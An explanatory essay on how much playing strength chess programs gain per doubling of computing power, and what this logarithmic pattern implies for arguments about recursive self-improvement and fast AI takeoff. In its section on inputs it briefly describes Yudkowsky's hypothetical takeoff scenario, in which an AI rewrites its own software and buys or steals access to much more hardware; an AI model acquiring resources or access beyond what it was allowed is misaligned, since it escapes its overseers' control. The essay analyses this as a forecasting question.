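# How much capability each doubling of computing power adds, and what that implies for fast AI takeoff

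## The observation, the Elo scale and the argument about takeoff

Chess programs gain a similar number of rating points each time the computing power behind them doubles. In *Elo versus speed*, a post on a forum for chess programmers, Peter Osterlund gives the "old rule" as 50 to 70 points for each doubling of speed, though his own program seemed to gain a good deal more when he rewrote it in a faster language. Programs for Go and some other board games follow a broadly similar pattern, as do measurements in several fields unrelated to games. This pattern, in which multiplying the input by a given factor always adds the same amount to the output, is called logarithmic returns. For example, a program would gain as much from going from one second of calculation to two as from going from 1,000 seconds to 2,000.

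If AI systems come to do the research that produces better AI systems, improvement could feed on itself, and some researchers expect a runaway acceleration, or intelligence explosion. Sceptics cite the pattern in chess as evidence against this. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that chess ratings had risen only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. He inferred that machines designing better machines need not set off an explosion. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), had already described a similar outcome, without endorsing it, as an "intelligence fizzle".

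The argument against a fast takeoff starts with an AI system that does AI research and finds a way to double its computing power, or to get twice as much out of the computers it has. If its research skill behaves like a chess rating, the doubling adds a fixed amount of skill. The slightly better researcher must then find another doubling, which will add no more skill than the first. The process would run away only if each round made the next one much shorter, and a fixed gain in skill looks too small for that.

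The argument is still in use. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reasons from diminishing returns that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, summarizes the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and cites, on the other side, new evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research inside at least one company.

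### The Elo scale

Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. Each player has a number, the Elo rating (R in formulas), and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result between them. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, then for the higher-rated player

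expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts one point and a draw half a point, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. An expected score of 0.75 could mean 75 wins and 25 losses in a hundred games, or 50 wins and 50 draws; the formula does not distinguish between them.

Measured gains from doubling a chess program's computing power range from just over ten Elo points to over 300. Three rating differences illustrate the scale.

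| Rating difference d | 10^(−d/400) | Expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.923 | 52% | 1.08 to 1 |
| 70 | 0.668 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 335 | 0.145 | 87% | 6.9 to 1 |

An edge of 14 points is hard to detect. In a match of 100 games without draws, chance alone typically moves the result by about five wins either way, so a score of 52 to 48 is very weak evidence that one side is stronger. It takes about 2,500 such games to reduce the chance variation to one percentage point. At 70 points the stronger side wins three games for every two it loses, which a match of a few hundred games will show clearly. At 335 points, twenty games are usually enough to show which side is stronger.

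After an event, a federation compares the points a player scored with the points the formula predicted, then changes the player's rating by the difference times a multiplier. For example, if a player rated 1613 scores 2.5 out of 5 when the formula predicted 2.88, a multiplier of 32 lowers the rating to 1601.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no predictions, so a percentage increase in a program's rating is meaningless. Ratings are also comparable only within a pool of players who play one another, and because programs mostly play other programs, comparisons between them and humans are rough. Players rated 2500 or above are mostly grandmasters, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Felten's follow-up post, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, puts the open-source program Stockfish at around 3400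 as of early 2018.

A player's Elo rating R can also be expressed as a playing strength, 10^(R/400), which Felten calls "ExpElo". This scale gives the same predictions as Elo, but they depend on the ratio of two players' strengths instead of the difference between their ratings. A player with three times an opponent's playing strength should earn three points for every one the opponent earns, which is an expected score of 75%. A 400-point rating advantage corresponds to ten times the playing strength, and a 70-point advantage to about one and a half times.

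A program that gains 70 Elo points from every doubling of computing power gains 700 from ten doublings, while its computing power grows about a thousandfold and its playing strength about 56-fold. Plotted against the number of doublings, the same results form a straight line in Elo points and an exponential curve in playing strength. People disagree about which is the better measure of ability.

### Search compute, training compute and better programs

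"Twice the computing power" can refer to different things, and arguments about takeoff often run them together.

Search compute is the computing power a program uses while it plays or answers. A chess program on a machine twice as fast, or with twice as long for each move, can examine about twice as many positions before moving. Osterlund's rule is about changes in search compute when the program stays the same.

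Training compute is the computing power developers use to produce a model before anyone uses it. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself and finished this training before its first match. Training happens once, and the result can then be used in any number of games. Language models also use computing power in both ways, with a large amount going to training and a smaller amount to each answer. A measurement of how much capability one of these uses adds may not apply to the other.

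Algorithmic progress means that better programs get more performance from the same computing power. Chess is an example. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, which the LessWrong contributor hippke published in August 2020, a modern version of the chess program Stockfish reached the same level on a kind of home computer sold in 1994. In this experiment, the newer programs' advantage was equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of computing power, or ten years. Researchers often combine hardware and software into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the programs that use it.

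Felten's own graph shows the problem with mixing these inputs. It plots the ratings of chess programs by year from the 1980s onwards, while both the machines and the programs were improving. He gives the historical rise as about 50 points a year and the doubling time of computing power as 18 months. If hardware caused the whole rise, each doubling added 75 points, close to the programmers' rule. But Felten also writes that the programs improved at a similar exponential pace. If the two rates were equal, effective compute doubled every nine months, and each of those doublings added only about 38 points. The graph is good evidence that chess ratings rose steadily over time, but it is weak evidence of how much a doubling adds. The choice between the two figures can't be settled from the graph because nobody held one input fixed while varying the other.

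The distinction also matters for self-improving AI, because such a system could not increase every input equally quickly. In Yudkowsky's scenario for a rapid takeoff, the AI starts with what is immediately available, rewriting its own software and buying or stealing access to much more existing hardware. New chip factories come later. Someone who thinks better software will drive takeoff therefore needs to know what software research yields, and a chess program's performance on a faster machine is at best indirect evidence about that.

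### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, briefly stated the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). The best-known version is in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

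This reasoning leaves open how much better each machine is than the one that designed it and how long the design takes, and both matter. Suppose each new machine improves on its predecessor by half as much as the previous one did. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The evidence from chess is relevant because the truth of this premise depends on the size of returns.

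In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The argument from chess is a quantitative version of this doubt.

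### What "fast" can mean

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Writers differ on how much human involvement the term allows. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, uses it more loosely in *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) for AI that can make better AI, which can in turn make better AI, and he notes that the field has long used AI to improve AI. The looser sense is more useful here because the feedback can start while people still direct the work.

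Fast takeoff means that AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less. (Naam allows up to a year.) Discussions of it tend to mix up claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is that progress accelerates, with each equal step taking less time than the last. The most detailed recent evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, and Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated that scores of Anthropic's models on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. The estimate calls for some caution because the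 index is Anthropic's own version of a public one, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even if the estimate is correct, a single doubling of the pace is acceleration but falls far short of an explosion.

Another claim is that progress is quick in calendar time, which doesn't require acceleration. At Felten's 50 points a year, chess programs would go from 2500, about where grandmasters begin, to Carlsen's record in a little under eight years. At a constant rate ten times as high, they would take about nine months. Progress that accelerates from a very slow start, however, can take decades to get far.

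A sudden jump is progress in one step that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. Some of Felten's readers thought that AlphaZero was such a jump and that it refuted his argument. He roughly estimated that AlphaZero played at an Elo rating of around 3500, about 100 points above Stockfish, which is about two years of progress at the historical rate. That is noticeable, but small compared with the jumps that worry people about takeoff.

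Good's wording covers more than one of these. In his 1962 essay, he explains "explosive" as far faster than anything that has ever occurred in any science, which compares the rate of progress with earlier rates. He also makes a claim about progress in calendar time in the same passage, where he expects medicine to make "giant strides every month".

A constant gain per doubling bears most directly on acceleration. Estimating how long a takeoff would last also requires an assumption about how quickly the doublings arrive, and the pattern leaves open whether a new method could improve performance a lot at once. We therefore need to ask whether the pattern holds over the whole range of computing power, in chess and outside it, and whether the sceptics' conclusion follows where it does hold.

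## Why doubling a chess program's speed adds a similar number of points each time

A conventional chess program chooses a move by looking ahead through the moves it could make, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. It follows from simple arithmetic that each doubling of speed lets the program look about the same distance further ahead. Researchers have found in experiments that each extra step of looking ahead adds a similar number of rating points.

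### From speed to depth

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position has branches of its own. The number of branches at each position is the branching factor. The computer scientist Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a chess position usually has between 30 and 40 legal moves. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side.

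With a branching factor of b, looking d plies ahead means examining about b^d positions. Conversely, a program with time for N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

Doubling N therefore adds log 2 / log b plies, whatever N was to begin with.

When the program reaches the end of a line, it scores the position, mostly by counting the pieces, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. It then works back towards the root using a procedure called minimax, taking the highest available score when it is the program's turn to move and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

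A method called alpha-beta pruning lets programs get the same answer without examining the whole tree. Suppose a program has worked out that its first candidate move leads to a score of 3 against the best defence. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that holds the score to 2. The opponent may have an even stronger reply, but the second move is already worse than the first, so the program can drop it without looking at the remaining replies.

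The saving is largest when the program tries the best moves first. It has to check every reply to confirm that a move is good, but needs only one good reply to reject a move. With ideal ordering, it tries every move on about every other ply and only one move on the plies in between. This cuts the number of positions from b^d to about b^(d/2), which amounts to replacing the branching factor with its square root, or from 35 to about 5.9. Regan writes that programs can often come close to this best case, and that such pruning lowers the effective branching factor to about 6.

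| Depth in plies | Positions, branching factor 35 | Positions, branching factor 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 36 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,296 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 46,656 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.7 million |

Pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach in a given time, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth. Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of speed.

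*How Computers Play Chess* (Levy and Newborn, 1991) also estimates that a program needs six times the speed to search one ply deeper. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from this estimate to work out the effect of hardware. On this estimate, doubling the speed adds log 2 / log 6, or 0.39 of a ply. This is an average over many moves. Programs usually search to a depth of one ply, then two, then three, until their time runs out, so a program twice as fast will complete an extra round in some positions and not in others.

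### From depth to rating

Extra depth should help because it lets a program find consequences it would otherwise miss. If a program stops searching just after its queen has captured a defended pawn, it will count the pawn as a gain, when one more ply would reveal the loss of the queen. Real programs avoid this mistake by following captures and checks beyond their normal depth, but they can still miss slower threats that take effect just past that depth.

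Searching deeper can also make up for a lack of chess knowledge. The 1980 world computer championship ended in a tie between Belle, a machine built for fast search, and Chaos, a program that examined only selected moves. Belle won the play-off convincingly, and *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence for the claim up to that time. None of this shows how many points a ply is worth, or whether the fifth ply is worth as much as the fourth.

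In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson measured the effect of searching deeper using Belle, a chess machine he and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories in 1977. He had Belle play twenty-game matches against an identical copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. By the Elo formula, these results correspond to rating differences of about 240 and 170 points. In a second experiment, versions searching between four and nine plies all played one another, again in twenty-game matches.

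Grace gives the overall result as about 200 points per ply between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, with smaller gains above that. Combining this with Levy and Newborn's estimate gives the gain per doubling:

gain per doubling = points per ply / log₂(branching factor) = 200 / log₂(6) ≈ 200 / 2.58 ≈ 77 points

Thompson's two sides differed only in depth, so neither could benefit from better chess knowledge, but they played too few games to measure the gain precisely. In a twenty-game match, chance can easily move the score by nearly two points either way, so the gain in the first of the two matches above could be anywhere from about 155 to 365 Elo points.

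The figure of 77 points per doubling is therefore approximate, and the experiments can't really distinguish it from the 100 that Newborn had suggested earlier. With a branching factor of 5.5, 100 points per doubling comes to about 250 points per ply. Condon and Thompson thought that this relation also fitted Belle's results between four and six plies.

Thompson later used the higher figure, recalling in the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005) that each doubling in that era added a hundred points. He believed the curve had to level off eventually, but said Belle was still on its steep part, so nobody could tell where. He also remembered a rough calculation that a program searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title. This was a good forecast, since a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan cites, puts Deep Blue at 13 plies. But Deep Blue also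 had far more chess knowledge than Belle, so depth alone does not explain its win over Kasparov.

Levy and Newborn looked for support in the historical record and found that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each additional ply that faster hardware allowed. Grace is sceptical, because this would mean that better software contributed roughly nothing in eleven years. Most of the period also came after the best programs had passed 2,000 points, where Belle's results would predict smaller gains. I think the objection is right. The historical match looks like a coincidence, so it shouldn't count as support for the Belle experiments.

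Modern programs search less promising moves to a reduced depth, and they abandon a line early if one side would be winning even after giving up a turn. Regan writes that such methods can bring the effective branching factor below 2, so that doubling the speed lets a program search more than one ply deeper. If each extra ply still added 200 points, a doubling would now add more than 200.

A doubling adds much less, because a ply is no longer worth as much. In *Computer Chess Strength*, the forum user jack512 asked whether newer methods had changed Thompson's relation between speed and rating. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, replied that an extra ply was now worth about 50 points. A more selective search goes deeper but overlooks more, which cancels part of the gain from the extra depth. Hyatt put the gain from doubling the time at 50 to 70 points, a little lower than thirty years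 before. With a branching factor of 1.8, the formula converts 50 points per ply to 59 points per doubling, which is within Hyatt's range.

The programmer Ed Schröder, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, also credits the lower branching factor with keeping the gain from a doubling so large after twenty years of stronger programs. The gain thus stayed steady over the decades because two large changes happened to offset each other. The arithmetic of the tree explains why one program should gain a fixed amount of depth per doubling, but not why programs from 1980 and 2010 should gain similar numbers of points.

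### Why the estimates differ

Osterlund believed, from memory, that the old rule of 50 to 70 points per doubling came from Levy and Newborn's book. In the discussion *How many ELO-points can i expect for getting an Engine 20% faster*, Byrne (2003) agreed with a typical estimate of 40 or 50 points, while another participant had seen anything from 40 to 100. At 50 points per doubling, a 20% speedup adds 50 × log₂(1.2), or about 13 points.

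Part of the spread comes from how people measure speed. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has programs play one another on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings* reports that the association rated Shredder 7.0 at 2768 on a 1200 MHz processor and 2697 on an older 450 MHz model. The clock speeds differ by 1.4 doublings, so the 71-point gap comes to about 50 points per doubling.

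A newer chip usually also does more work in each clock cycle. If this one did 50% more, the machine was four times as fast overall, and the same gap comes to only about 35 points per doubling. In *Increase in Elo ..Question For The Experts*, Steve B asked what a program would gain by moving from a 66 MHz machine to one at 866 MHz, and Hyatt cautioned that clock speed is not always a good guide to how fast a program runs. Shredder's rating on the slower machine also rested on 140 games, so an error of 25 points would be unremarkable. That alone could move the first estimate to anywhere between about 33 and 68 points per doubling.

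In 2008 the Swedish association switched its standard hardware to machines with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores (processing units on the same chip), and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. To separate these effects, Grace used another rating list's results for Rybka, a leading program of the time, and estimated that each doubling of the number of cores added 30 to 60 points and the move to 64 bits added about 30. Grace concluded that the doubling of processor speed added only 0 to 30 points.

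This is only weak evidence that speed had become almost worthless. Four times as many cores is two doublings, worth 60 to 120 points on the Rybka figures. Subtracting that and the 30 points for 64 bits from the total gain of 120 leaves between -30 and 30 points, and this remainder includes all the errors in the other estimates. Grace adds that the results are close to the programmers' folklore of 60 points for doubling speed and 40 for doubling processors. I find the match rather loose, since those figures predict a rise of 140 points before counting the move to 64 bits, and the whole change produced only 120.

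#### More processors

Doubling the number of processors adds less playing strength than doubling the speed of one processor, because alpha-beta pruning works best when moves are searched one after another. The program uses the result for the first move to decide which other moves it can skip. Processors that search several moves at once start before that result is available, so they do some work that a single processor would have avoided.

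In *When PC double speed how do we calculate the Elo Gained?*, Larry Kaufman, who worked on the program Komodo and posts as lkaufman (2021), gives a rule for converting between extra processors and extra speed. For most good programs of the preceding decade, four threads (parts of the search running in parallel) were about as good as one thread running three times as fast. Before programs adopted small neural networks to score positions, most gained roughly 100 points on one rating list when they went from one processor to four. That gain comes to 50 points per doubling of processors but 63 per doubling of speed, because a threefold speed-up is only 1.58 doublings.

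#### The choice of opponents

In November 2003, programmers discussed a claim that the Swedish figures implied only 35 points per doubling, well below Thompson's result. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, suggested that the opponents might explain the difference. A program playing a slower copy of itself examines everything the copy examines and a little more. Both score positions the same way, so only the extra depth separates them. The Swedish list pits a program on a faster machine against different programs on slower ones, so differences in chess knowledge also affect the results. Nerici guessed that the gain against humans would be smaller still, because programs resemble one another more than they resemble people.

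Osterlund's own test allows a rough check. He ran three programs at three speeds each, and every version played every other. His figures average about 160 points per doubling when a program played slower copies of itself and about 140 when it played the other two programs. The difference is in the direction Nerici expected, but it is modest, and each figure that went into these averages has a margin of error of about 30 points.

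Self-play can mislead even about whether a change helps, as a case from the replies to Osterlund shows. The programmer of Diep, a chess program, tried a form of pruning that let it search two plies deeper. The deeper version beat the original in direct play, but the original did significantly better against other programs.

Another reply pointed out that large opening books reduce the gain. A program with such a book plays its first moves from a stored list, and extra speed makes no difference until the list runs out.

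#### Very fast games

Osterlund's programs gained between 106 and 182 points per doubling, far above the old rule even after allowing for self-play. His games were extremely fast, with 6, 12 or 24 seconds for 60 moves, and the gain per doubling is larger in fast games than in slow ones. Kaufman replied that the results matched his experience with Komodo. His rule of thumb was two points for each 1% increase in speed in very fast games and about one point at slower time limits, or roughly 140 and 70 points per doubling.

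In *Elo Increase per Doubling*, Hair tested whether short games had inflated the results. He had the program Gaviota play ten different opponents, starting with one minute per game plus one second per move. He then gave Gaviota two, four and eight times as long without changing the opponents' time. Gaviota played 2,000 games at each setting, and the three doublings added 83, 85 and 77 points.

In an earlier test with games about a tenth as long, a slightly older version of Gaviota gained an average of 104 points per doubling. H. G. Muller, another programmer, pointed out that delays in passing moves between programs could distort games that fast. With 200 milliseconds per move and a 20-millisecond delay, the program has 180 milliseconds to think. Doubling the time per move to 400 milliseconds leaves it 380, which is 2.11 times as much. Correcting for this removes only about 7 of the 104 points,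 so the delay does not explain the whole difference between the two tests.

Hair's measurement is the best guide here to what a doubling adds for a program of that generation, because he changed only the thinking time, used a range of opponents and played enough games to keep the error small. But he tested only one program over three doublings, all in fairly quick games. He thought the gain might fall to 40–70 points at tournament time limits.

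## Where the gain in chess shrinks, and why

Hair's three doublings covered too narrow a range to show whether the gain per doubling changes with speed. In every test of conventional chess programs over eight to twelve doublings, the gain shrinks, from well over 100 points in very fast games to between about 20 and 80 at the last doubling.

### The Stockfish 8 experiment

In July 2021, hippke repeated the comparison of Stockfish with older machines in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Stockfish 8, from 2016, had a rating of 3302 on the CCRL list, a widely used ranking of chess programs, with 15 minutes for 40 moves on an old Athlon processor. At that pace it examined about 17.5 million positions per move. A machine ten times as fast could examine the same number in 2.24 seconds per move, or 90 seconds for 40 moves.

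hippke had this version play a copy of itself with only 45 seconds, then kept halving the time until the program examined about 4,300 positions per move. That took twelve halvings. Subtracting each result from the previous rating gives a rating for every speed.

| Positions per move | Rating | Doublings | Average gain per doubling | Smallest and largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 137,000 | 1903 to 2977 | 5 | 215 | 86 and 335 |
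| 137,000 to 1.1 million | 2977 to 3205 | 3 | 76 | 53 and 108 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 4 | 24 | 14 and 35 |

The programmers' rule of 50 to 70 points fits only the middle of this range.

The individual results are noisy. The first match, with its 14-point gain, had 100 games. If about 60% of them were draws, chance alone would typically move the result by about 20 points, so this match can't show that the extra time helped. Averaging the top four steps reduces the error to about 11 points, small enough to show that the average gain over those steps was well below 76 points.

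hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 for the slower half of the experiment, but the gains still jumped around, with 86 points between steps of 175 and 277. Chance should cause errors of only about 15 points in matches of that length. If hippke kept halving the clock, the weakest version had about half a millisecond per move, and delays of the kind Muller described could easily distort such games.

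### Houdini, Komodo and other versions of Stockfish

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos avoided timing problems by fixing the number of positions examined per move instead of the time. In 2013 he had the program Houdini 3 play copies of itself that examined half as many positions, with 5,000 games at each of the fastest settings and 1,000 at the slowest. The gain from doubling fell at every step, from 303 points between 2,000 and 4,000 positions per move to 78 points between 4 million and 8 million.

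Houdini and Stockfish 8 gained similar amounts from each doubling up to about a million positions per move. The eight doublings from about 4,000 positions added 1,445 points to Houdini and 1,302 to Stockfish. The next three doublings added 250 points to Houdini but only 83 to Stockfish.

Other tests of Stockfish gave results closer to Houdini's. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports an older match in which one side had a minute per game plus 0.6 seconds per move and the other had eight times as long. The side with more time was 218 points stronger over 1,000 games, or 73 points per doubling. At a million positions per second, the two sides would search roughly 1.6 million and 13 million positions per move, which spans most of the range where hippke measured 24 points.

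In the 2020 test *Elo gain by core doubling*, fastgm repeatedly doubled the number of threads Stockfish 11 used, from 1 to 64, and played 3,000 games at each step. The gains were 91, 81, 66, 49, 46 and 47 Elo points. The last doubling raised the search from about 15 million to 28 million positions per move and still added 47 points, even though parallel search wastes some of the work. Stockfish 11 had a setting that made it avoid draws, which one reader pointed out would increase the gains. Komodo 14, which had no such setting, gained 33 points at the same step.

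The figure of 24 points is therefore probably too low for Stockfish in general. It may be low because the example command in hippke's post doesn't include a file of opening positions. Without one, every game begins from the normal starting position, where two strong programs usually draw. But the gain clearly does shrink as the programs get more time. The wiki's results imply about 131 points per doubling for Stockfish in faster games, starting from ten seconds per side, and 73 in the slower match.

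A more recent test found no decline, but it was too imprecise to rule one out. In *Efficient Thinking*, Alsakka (2026) combined a small neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the lines of play that look most promising. Going from 800 to 12,800 simulations per move raised the rating from 2734 to 2967, an average of 58 points per doubling. The error margins on those ratings are 76 and 115 points, so the average could be anywhere from about 25 to 90.

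### More draws

Strong programs draw more often when they have more time. Andreas Strangmüller measured this in 2016 with Komodo 9.3, in matches of 3,000 games in which one side had twice as much time as the other. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results for eight successive doublings, four of which appear here.

| Time for the side with more | Gain | Wins | Draws | Losses |
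|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds + 0.2 per move | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 160 seconds + 1.6 per move | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 640 seconds + 6.4 per move | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 2,560 seconds + 25.6 per move | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

The side with more time hardly ever lost at any speed, but many of its wins turned into draws. A high draw rate pulls the score towards 50% and the rating difference towards zero.

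By a rough estimate, the rise in draws accounts for between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the decline. The side with more time won 7.7 games for each one it lost at the fastest setting, and 4.3 at the slowest. If draws had risen from 49% to 77% while the ratio stayed at 7.7, the gain would have fallen from 144 points to 63, close to the 51 that Strangmüller measured. If only the ratio had changed, the gain would have fallen to 114.

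Houdini's draw rate also rose over the twelve doublings, from 16% to 64%, while the ratio of wins to losses fell from 11 to 4. Laskos couldn't tell whether the ratio would keep falling in longer games or level off, and called it "a bit of a mystery".

### A ceiling at perfect play

A program that always chose a best possible move could not improve any further, so chess ratings must have an upper limit. Felten, in CITP's post on measuring AI performance, shows why a player who makes few errors must already be close to it. Suppose Alice plays a non-optimal move 1% of the time and a game lasts 50 moves for each player. She will make about one error every two games, and Felten takes this to mean that she plays half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent she breaks even in those games. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 25%, and

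400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points

is the most by which the perfect player can be ahead of her.

Some of Alice's errors would fall in the same game, so she would play about 60% of her games perfectly (0.99^50). That reduces the maximum gap to about 145 points. With an error rate of 0.1%, the gap would be at most 17 points, and no amount of further computing power could gain her more than that.

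Regan derives a similar limit from draws. If a program can draw a fraction d of its games against any opponent, it scores at least d/2 points per game on average. No opponent can then be more than 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d) rating points stronger, which is 191 points if d is a half and 35 points if d is nine-tenths. The program might have to vary its moves a little, because an opponent who could predict them exactly might find a way to beat it every time.

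Where the ceiling lies is much less certain. Felten, citing Regan's research, estimated it at around 3600, about 200 points above Stockfish at the start of 2018, and expected progress to flatten out within a few years. But later versions kept improving. In the wiki's tests with five seconds per side, Stockfish 15 was between 468 and 564 points stronger than Stockfish 8, depending on the openings. The Stockfish team claims that version 18 is up to 46 points stronger than version 17. Five-second games leave more room for errors than tournament games do, so these gains don't disprove the estimate of 3600, but they make it look low.

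Ratings above 4000 don't settle the question either. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) puts the program Torch at 4090, but on a separate list for Fischer Random chess, a variant with shuffled starting positions, so the rating can't be compared with Regan's estimate.

Extrapolating from the measured gains gives widely differing answers. Laskos fitted a curve to Houdini's results, added up all the future doublings and arrived at a ceiling of 4870. He also offered a simpler rule of thumb, in which N is the number of positions per move:

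gain per doubling ≈ 18,100 / (ln N)²

A reader who added up the gains from this formula got a ceiling between about 4540 and 4590. A third curve, in which each gain is 12% smaller than the one before, matches all twelve results to within about 12 points. On that curve, the ceiling is about 600 points above the strongest version tested, compared with nearly 2,000 on Laskos's curve. All three curves fit the data well, so we can't tell from them how far away the ceiling is.

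Endgames provide more direct evidence that programs have reached the limit in one part of the game. Endgame tables list the perfect result for every position with a small number of pieces. In the wiki's tests, access to tables for up to six pieces added about 15 points to Stockfish versions 6 to 11 but less than 3 to Stockfish 15. Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, passes on a result for Stockfish 17.1 that shows no gain over 50,000 games. At least in fast games, Stockfish now seems to play these endings well enough that perfect information no longer improves its results.

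Closeness to the ceiling can't explain the whole decline, though. Houdini's gain had more than halved, from 303 to 134 points, while its rating was still well below 3000. Belle's gains began to shrink above a rating of about 2000.

The wiki's comparison of Stockfish versions is also hard to explain by strength alone. Each version played with the normal time and with 20% more. The extra time was worth about 38 points to Stockfish 7 and 40 to Stockfish 11, which was 231 points stronger. The gain dropped to about 25 points only in the next four versions, which scored positions with a neural network.

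### Fewer changes of mind

A deeper search can improve a program's play only if it changes the move. In *The law of diminishing returns*, Schröder (2002) counted how often his program Rebel changed its choice at each depth, starting from more than 100,000 positions. The second ply changed the move in 39% of positions, the eighth in 22%, the twelfth in 10% and the sixteenth in 3%. He took this as a sign of sharply diminishing returns.

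The later figures probably exaggerate the decline. Rebel searched 90% of the positions to eight plies but only 2% to sixteen. Positions that a program can search that deeply tend to be simple, with forced moves or few pieces, and the best move is often obvious early in the search. The fall from 39% to 22% doesn't have this problem, because nearly all the positions are still in the sample.

Schröder also found that the score changed by at least half a pawn in 3.1% of positions at the ninth ply and 5.1% at the sixteenth, so deeper searches were still finding important things. He warned, however, that in many of these positions one side was already winning easily.

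A change of move is also not always an improvement, since the old move may have been just as good. Even so, the counts help to explain why the gains shrink. The cause could be that each extra ply improves play less, or that each doubling adds fewer plies, and the wiki's figures for Stockfish 9 point away from the second explanation. From the starting position, the program gained about 1.3 plies per doubling between depths 10 and 20, and about 2 between depths 20 and 30. This is only one position, but it suggests that a doubling adds more depth in long searches than in short ones, and that the gain shrinks because each extra ply improves play less.

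### Tuning and memory

Developers might also have tuned their programs for certain speeds. A reader of hippke's post, surprised that the gain was already so small at a million positions per move, asked whether programmers concentrate on faster games. hippke replied that the incentives are mixed. Well-known competitions use games of 3 to 90 minutes, which rewards good play at many millions of positions per move. But developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they mostly test with very short ones. hippke thought nobody optimises below that range.

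Tuning could make a program unusually weak at very low speeds, which would inflate the first few gains, but it explains the whole decline less convincingly. If tuning were the main cause, the gain should stay steady at the speeds developers care about and then drop. Instead, the gains of Houdini and Komodo fall gradually over the whole range. A proper test would be to retune one program for a different speed and measure its gains again.

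Memory probably has a small effect. A program stores positions it has already analysed so that it doesn't have to repeat the work, and a longer search fills this store. In the wiki's test of Stockfish 15.1, with four minutes per game plus 2.4 seconds per move, cutting the memory from 256 to 64 megabytes made no clear difference. Each of the next three halvings lowered the rating by about 10 points, and each of the last three lowered it by between 15 and 28 points. Strangmüller gave Komodo the same 128 megabytes at every speed. If a full store affects Komodo as it does Stockfish, the gain of 51 points in the slowest match might have been 10 to 20 points higher with more memory.

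### Gwern's objection

The writer Gwern, commenting on hippke's post, doubted the older reports of flattening. Thompson had described Belle's curve as levelling off, but he stopped testing in the 1980s and looked only at how many points each extra ply added. Gwern suspected that chess programmers had mistaken a logarithm or a power law for a plateau. A program that gains 70 points from every doubling also appears to flatten out on a graph with a linear scale for computing power, because each further 70 points takes twice as much computing power as the last.

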